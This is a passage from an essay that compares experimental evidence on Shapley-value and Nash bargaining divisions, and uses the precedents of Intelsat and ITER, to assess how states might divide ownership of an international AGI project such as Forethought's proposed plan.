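The last three columns give the indispensable player's share. Under the Shapley value, this share should rise by a third of a point for every extra point a two-player deal is worth. In the experiment, it rose by 0.08 points.

Nash bargaining comes closer, but this is only weak evidence that people follow it. With solo values of zero, it gives an equal split, which was the most common outcome in every version. The students could easily have chosen an equal split without thinking about disagreement payoffs. Some groups threw away a point so that everyone could have exactly 33.

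In a fourth version, two of the players could make the full 100 together, and the third added nothing to any group. The Shapley value gives the third player nothing, and Nash bargaining gives 33.3. The third player received about 20 on average and got nothing in only 12 of 60 rounds. If governments behaved like these students, a state with no chips, capital or researchers to offer could still expect something from a joint project.

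When a two-player deal was worth 90 points, the indispensable player sometimes got more than 50, but only by dealing with one player and excluding the other. Each of these deals wasted at least 10 points. Many came in the last few seconds, after the weaker players had competed to offer better terms, so the excluded player may not have had time to respond. Some proposals included everyone and still gave the indispensable player a large share, but no group accepted one. A leader in AGI talks might likewise have to choose between a modest share of the full project and a large share of a smaller one.

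### Why older experiments supported the Shapley value

Murnighan and Roth had earlier found much stronger support for the Shapley value. In *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study* (1977), a monopolist bargained with two weaker players under six sets of conditions. Overall, the monopolist averaged about 65 points out of 100, close to the Shapley value of 66.7.

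The monopolist could already make the full 100 with either of the other players. This is the same game as the earlier example of a leader with two interchangeable suppliers of capital. A follow-up by Murnighan and Roth (1980), *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability On Coalition Bargaining*, added more suppliers. In groups of three to seven, one player owned a right shoe and each of the others owned a left shoe. A pair sold for 100 points, and single shoes were worthless. Half of the groups could send written messages. The owner of the right shoe got:

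| Players | Shapley | Nash | Average without messages | Average with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 67.8 | 57.7 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 25.0 | 80.5 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 83.2 | 71.8 |
| 6 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 85.8 | 71.5 |
| 7 | 85.7 | 14.3 | 95.4 | 78.8 |

Having more suppliers to choose from generally helped the owner of the right shoe, as the Shapley value predicts. Nash bargaining predicts the opposite. In the largest groups without messages, the suppliers competed so hard that the owner got even more than the Shapley value predicts, taking almost everything in most of the later rounds.

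But hardly any single agreement looked like a Shapley division. Of the 500 agreements, 483 left at least one player out. When three players bargained without messages, the owner of the right shoe typically took about two-thirds, one supplier took the rest and the other got nothing. The Shapley value predicted the players' average payoffs over many rounds, but states would probably form an AGI project only once, so a supplier that was left out couldn't count on another chance.

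Lu and Stancsics suggest two reasons why their results were so different. Their students could talk much more freely, and in the 1977 experiment messages had already tended to reduce the monopolist's payoff. Their third player also added something to the project, so leaving anyone out cost the group money. Two other differences may have mattered. The Zurich students changed roles between rounds, so someone who pushed for a large share could soon face the same demand from another player. In the 1980 experiment, players kept the same role throughout, and anyone who wanted to include everybody had to send each of the others a separate offer and get them all to accept.

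What players say may matter too. In two experiments reported in *Walking the Talk in Multiparty Bargaining*, McGinn, Milkman and Nöth found that talk of fairness moved three-party bargaining towards equal division, even though nothing the players said was binding. In Zurich, most messages about the bargaining didn't appeal to fairness, but these appeals were somewhat more common when the players' positions were very unequal. A leader that wanted its full Shapley share might therefore prefer separate talks with each possible partner to a summit where the others could talk to each other.

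### What impartial judges choose

People dividing money among others have no bargaining position to exploit, so their choices are better evidence of what they consider fair. *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020) gives the example of three musicians who can earn $900 as a trio. The three duos would earn $800, $600 and $400, and nobody can perform solo. The Shapley value pays the musicians $400, $300 and $200.

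On average, the judges chose a mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split. When the values came from other participants' performance in a quiz, the judges put about 37% of the weight on the Shapley value. With the musicians, the weight was around 55%, which would pay them roughly $355, $300 and $245. When the experimenters assigned the values at random instead of by quiz, the weight hardly changed. So people may give a state credit for an advantage it did little to earn, such as cheap hydroelectric power.

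Since none of the musicians could earn anything alone, the equal split was also the Nash bargaining division. The judges' choices therefore resemble the compromise states might adopt between the two rules, but we can't tell from them whether the judges cared about disagreement payoffs. To learn that, researchers need games in which some players can earn something alone.

In one such study, d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, asked online workers to divide 60 pieces of gold among three fictional video game players. Three of the games had the same Shapley value but different solo values:

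| Solo values | Shapley | Nash |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 10, 10 | 30, 15, 15 | 40, 10, 10 |
| 15, 0, 0 | 30, 15, 15 | 30, 15, 15 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 30, 15, 15 | 20, 20, 20 |

The pair values offset the differences in solo values, so anyone using the Shapley value would choose the same division each time. The 75 judges instead gave the most unequal divisions in the first game and the most equal in the third. In the first game, 14 of them chose a division close to 40, 10 and 10, compared with 3 in the second. D'Eon and Larson didn't test Nash bargaining, but the divisions changed in the direction it predicts.

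A second experiment, with 74 other judges, included games where solo values were a poor guide to the players' contributions. In one, the first player could earn 10 alone and the others nothing. The Shapley shares are 25, 25 and 10, while Nash bargaining gives 26.7, 16.7 and 16.7. Most judges chose a division between an equal split and giving everything to the first player, a range that includes the Nash division but not the Shapley one. They could have chosen such divisions without reasoning as Nash did, by starting from an equal split and adding a bonus for whoever did best alone.

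The judges also rejected the idea that a player who adds nothing should get nothing. Such players got nothing in only 11% of the relevant divisions. The judges did treat identical players alike, as both rules require.

If the public judges AI programs in the same way, it will probably give too much weight to solo values, because these are much easier to see than coalition values. Newspapers regularly compare American and Chinese models, but nobody publishes a score for what the Netherlands and South Korea could do together. However, people may not divide the gains from a treaty as they would divide rewards in a video game. One participant commented that players of such games usually divide their loot equally, and d'Eon and Larson suggest that a merger between companies might lead people to calculate more carefully.

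### How much does a good fallback help?

In two-player Nash bargaining, raising a player's disagreement payoff by one point raises that player's share by half a point. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, found that people responded only about half as strongly. With disagreement payoffs ranging from 5% to 45% of the total, an extra point raised a player's share by about 0.2 when both sides made a single demand at the same time, and by about 0.3 when they could exchange offers freely. Concern for the other player's payoff could explain these results, but risk aversion couldn't.

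People depart from an equal split more readily when it would give one side less than it would get without a deal. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen earn their disagreement payoffs by encoding words, at 15 pence a word, before dividing £10. About a quarter of the time, one player's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total. In those cases, players who could exchange offers freely exploited their positions about as fully as theory predicts.

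Suppose a leader and a laggard are dividing 100, and the laggard would get nothing if talks failed. If the leader could get 40 alone, Nash bargaining would give it 70, but it would get only 62 if its share rose from 50 by 0.3 for each point of solo value. If it could get 60 alone, it might get close to the 80 that Nash bargaining predicts. As the leader's solo value rose from 40 to 60, the laggard's share would then fall from 38 to about 20, a loss of about 18 points instead of the predicted 10. The share of a laggard relying on appeals to equality could therefore fall quickly once the leader could get half on its own.

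Face-to-face bargaining may make people more generous. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which one player could get roughly 80% of the money without a deal. Many of these players still agreed to an equal split. The players met in person, and those who agreed had to sign a record sheet together, so embarrassment may have influenced them. Heads of government also meet in person, but they would have to explain at home why they gave up so much.

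In Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments, players received their disagreement payoffs automatically if time ran out. A payoff that a player can get only by leaving should help even less, and *An Outside Option Experiment* supported that prediction. A solo value below half of the total would therefore probably help a leader less than the usual Nash formula suggests, both because the leader may be able to collect it only by leaving and because people may be reluctant to move far from an equal split.

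### Would states behave like students?

An equal split is an obvious choice for three students, but states would have to decide what "equal" means. Equal shares per country would give China and the Netherlands the same amount, while equal shares per person would give China nearly 80 times as much. Equal division might be much less attractive when each side can propose a different version of it.

Governments also bargain on behalf of other people. A student who gives up 10 points to be fair loses a few francs, whereas a minister who gives up a tenth of a project's gains may lose office. Unlike students, governments also have to worry that the others will spend their shares on weapons or a competing AI program.

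The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Anbarci and Feltovich found that moderately larger stakes made little difference, but no experimenter can offer anything like the gains from AGI. The experimenters also enforced every agreement and told the players what each coalition was worth. States would have neither advantage. Uncertainty about what each coalition is worth could make them more willing to accept a simple division, or it could lead each to believe the estimates that favored it.

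The experiments can't show what share a state would get. They do give some reason to doubt that states would arrive at Shapley shares on their own, since the Zurich students didn't, even though they knew all the values and there were only three players. States that wanted Shapley shares would probably have to write them into a treaty.

### What Intelsat's members agreed

The United States had a large lead in communications satellites when it helped to found Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. In exchange, they received a return on their investment and free access to all inventions and technical data. Intelsat divided votes by percentage, but it let every member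 copy the technology.

Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, which members estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. The founders' shares would shrink as more countries joined, but new members could never hold more than 17% in total. According to Forethought, this meant that the American share couldn't fall below 50.5%. However, reducing 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, so the figures don't quite match.

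The United States still couldn't decide everything alone, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed within 60 days.

The Shapley value can measure how much this mattered. Imagine the voters joining a proposal one at a time, and give each one credit for the orders in which its votes are the ones that make the proposal pass. If the European countries voted together, and so did Canada, Japan and Australia, their shares of voting power would be:

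| Important decisions | United States | Europe | Canada, Japan and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| After 60 days, where the lower requirement applied | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The 60-day rule made Europe replaceable, which turned a negotiation between two indispensable parties into one like Murnighan and Roth's game, with one indispensable player and two possible partners. The United States probably intended this effect, since it had insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, but they would have known what would happen if they failed to agree.

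Disagreement payoffs also influenced the terms. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised their technology wasn't good enough, so they negotiated for the best deal they could. COMSAT, the company the US government had set up to manage the satellites, raised $200 million from investors and had already ordered the first satellite before the interim agreements.

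Yet the United States may have had a weaker fallback than its technology suggests. It wanted to win influence in developing countries, and imposing a system on them would have undermined that aim. It also needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and to build or allow ground stations. A very rough calculation treats votes as shares of the gains and all the other members as one bloc with nothing to fall back on. Both rules then give the United States 60.1% if it could achieve only about a fifth of the total alone. A fallback that low is plausible only if much of what the United States wanted depended on other countries' consent.

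The founders had also agreed to negotiate permanent terms later. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink and Europe's bargaining position to improve, so the United States tried to prolong the interim period as much as possible. The permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, and ended COMSAT's control of its management after a transition period. They also made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

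The direction of this change fits both rules, but its size is harder to explain. In the same two-bloc calculation, an American share of 40% would require the other members' fallback to exceed the American one by a fifth of the total. That seems unlikely, since Intelsat still had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications. The rules for negotiating the new terms probably matter more. In the interim agreements of 1964, Europe had obtained a promise that every party would have a say in the outcome, and the final conference could settle disputed points by a two-thirds majority. Europe therefore gained from that promise as well as from any improvement in its technology.

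### ITER's unequal payments and shared know-how

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is a joint project that includes rivals. The European Union bears about 45% of the construction cost, while China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States bear about 9% each. Members contribute mostly by supplying components. Despite their unequal contributions, all seven share the know-how the project produces.

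ITER's members contribute different amounts but share its know-how equally, which makes sense because know-how can be copied. The European Union pays more but also hosts the reactor, which brings jobs and contracts. ITER won't sell electricity, so its members have never had to divide the kind of revenue that AGI might produce. It is a useful precedent for sharing know-how, but it provides little evidence of whether states would accept Shapley shares or Nash bargaining.

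### Who would own an "Intelsat for AGI"?

Forethought based much of its January 2026 plan for an AGI project on Intelsat. The plan, which it describes as work in progress, divides equity as follows:

| Owners | Equity | Main reason | Mostly based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | It leads in AI and would probably dominate without a deal | Fallback |
| Eight other founders | 15% | They already share intelligence with the United States or are essential to making chips | Contribution and the threat to withhold it |
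| All countries in good standing | 10% | It gives them a reason not to race or steal models | Payment for restraint |
| Other investors | 23% | Their money helps pay for successive training runs | Contribution |

Forethought's plan fixes each founder's equity first and then asks for a matching investment, so the founders' contributions don't determine their shares. Forethought justifies the American majority partly by what would probably happen without a deal, an argument much closer to Nash bargaining than to the Shapley value. It doesn't estimate any coalition values or calculate a surplus, so neither rule produced the 52% figure.

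The plan seems generous to the United States compared with Intelsat. The United States would hold about 78% of the equity among the founders alone, whereas it had 60.1% of Intelsat's votes. Yet Forethought argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, because it needs their chip-making equipment. Under either rule, greater dependence should normally reduce the American share. The allies might also have better threats than Europe had in the 1960s. Besides withholding equipment, they could offer to supply China or try to build their own AGI program. Forethought recommends that they form a coalition before approaching the United States, much as European countries negotiated together over Intelsat.

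The allies would have more power over major decisions than their equity suggests. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or choosing which company develops the AGI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. While the founders are the only voters, the United States could therefore block any major decision but would need five allies to pass one. By the Shapley value, the United States would have 44% of the power over these decisions and each ally about 7%, although the allies would own less than 2% of the equity each on average. On most other decisions, the United States could outvote everyone else.

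The 10% for countries in good standing is harder to justify by either rule. To qualify, a country must not attack members or train very large models without permission. Many countries couldn't train such a model anyway, so they would receive equity for giving up nothing. Under the Shapley value, they would get nothing unless they contributed something else, but the students and judges in the experiments would probably approve of giving them a share. Half of the 10% is divided equally among the countries and half by population, which avoids choosing between the two meanings of equality.

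This payment would be small for China, which would receive roughly 1% of the equity if it stayed outside the project and every eligible country qualified. In the wide-gap example, the laggard got 11.7% under the Shapley value and 16.7% under Nash bargaining. The plan also includes access to models, trade in AI products, promises not to use AI against a country's sovereignty, and a threat to cut off AI-related trade with countries that refuse its terms. China could buy more equity by joining. A government with a serious program of its own might reasonably expect more than this for stopping it.

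Like Intelsat's founders, the members would start with interim terms, and they would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's smaller members gained from renegotiating because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. If AGI instead made the United States less dependent on foreign chips and researchers, its allies would have much less to bargain with the second time. The allies would therefore have good reason to settle the permanent terms before the project succeeded.
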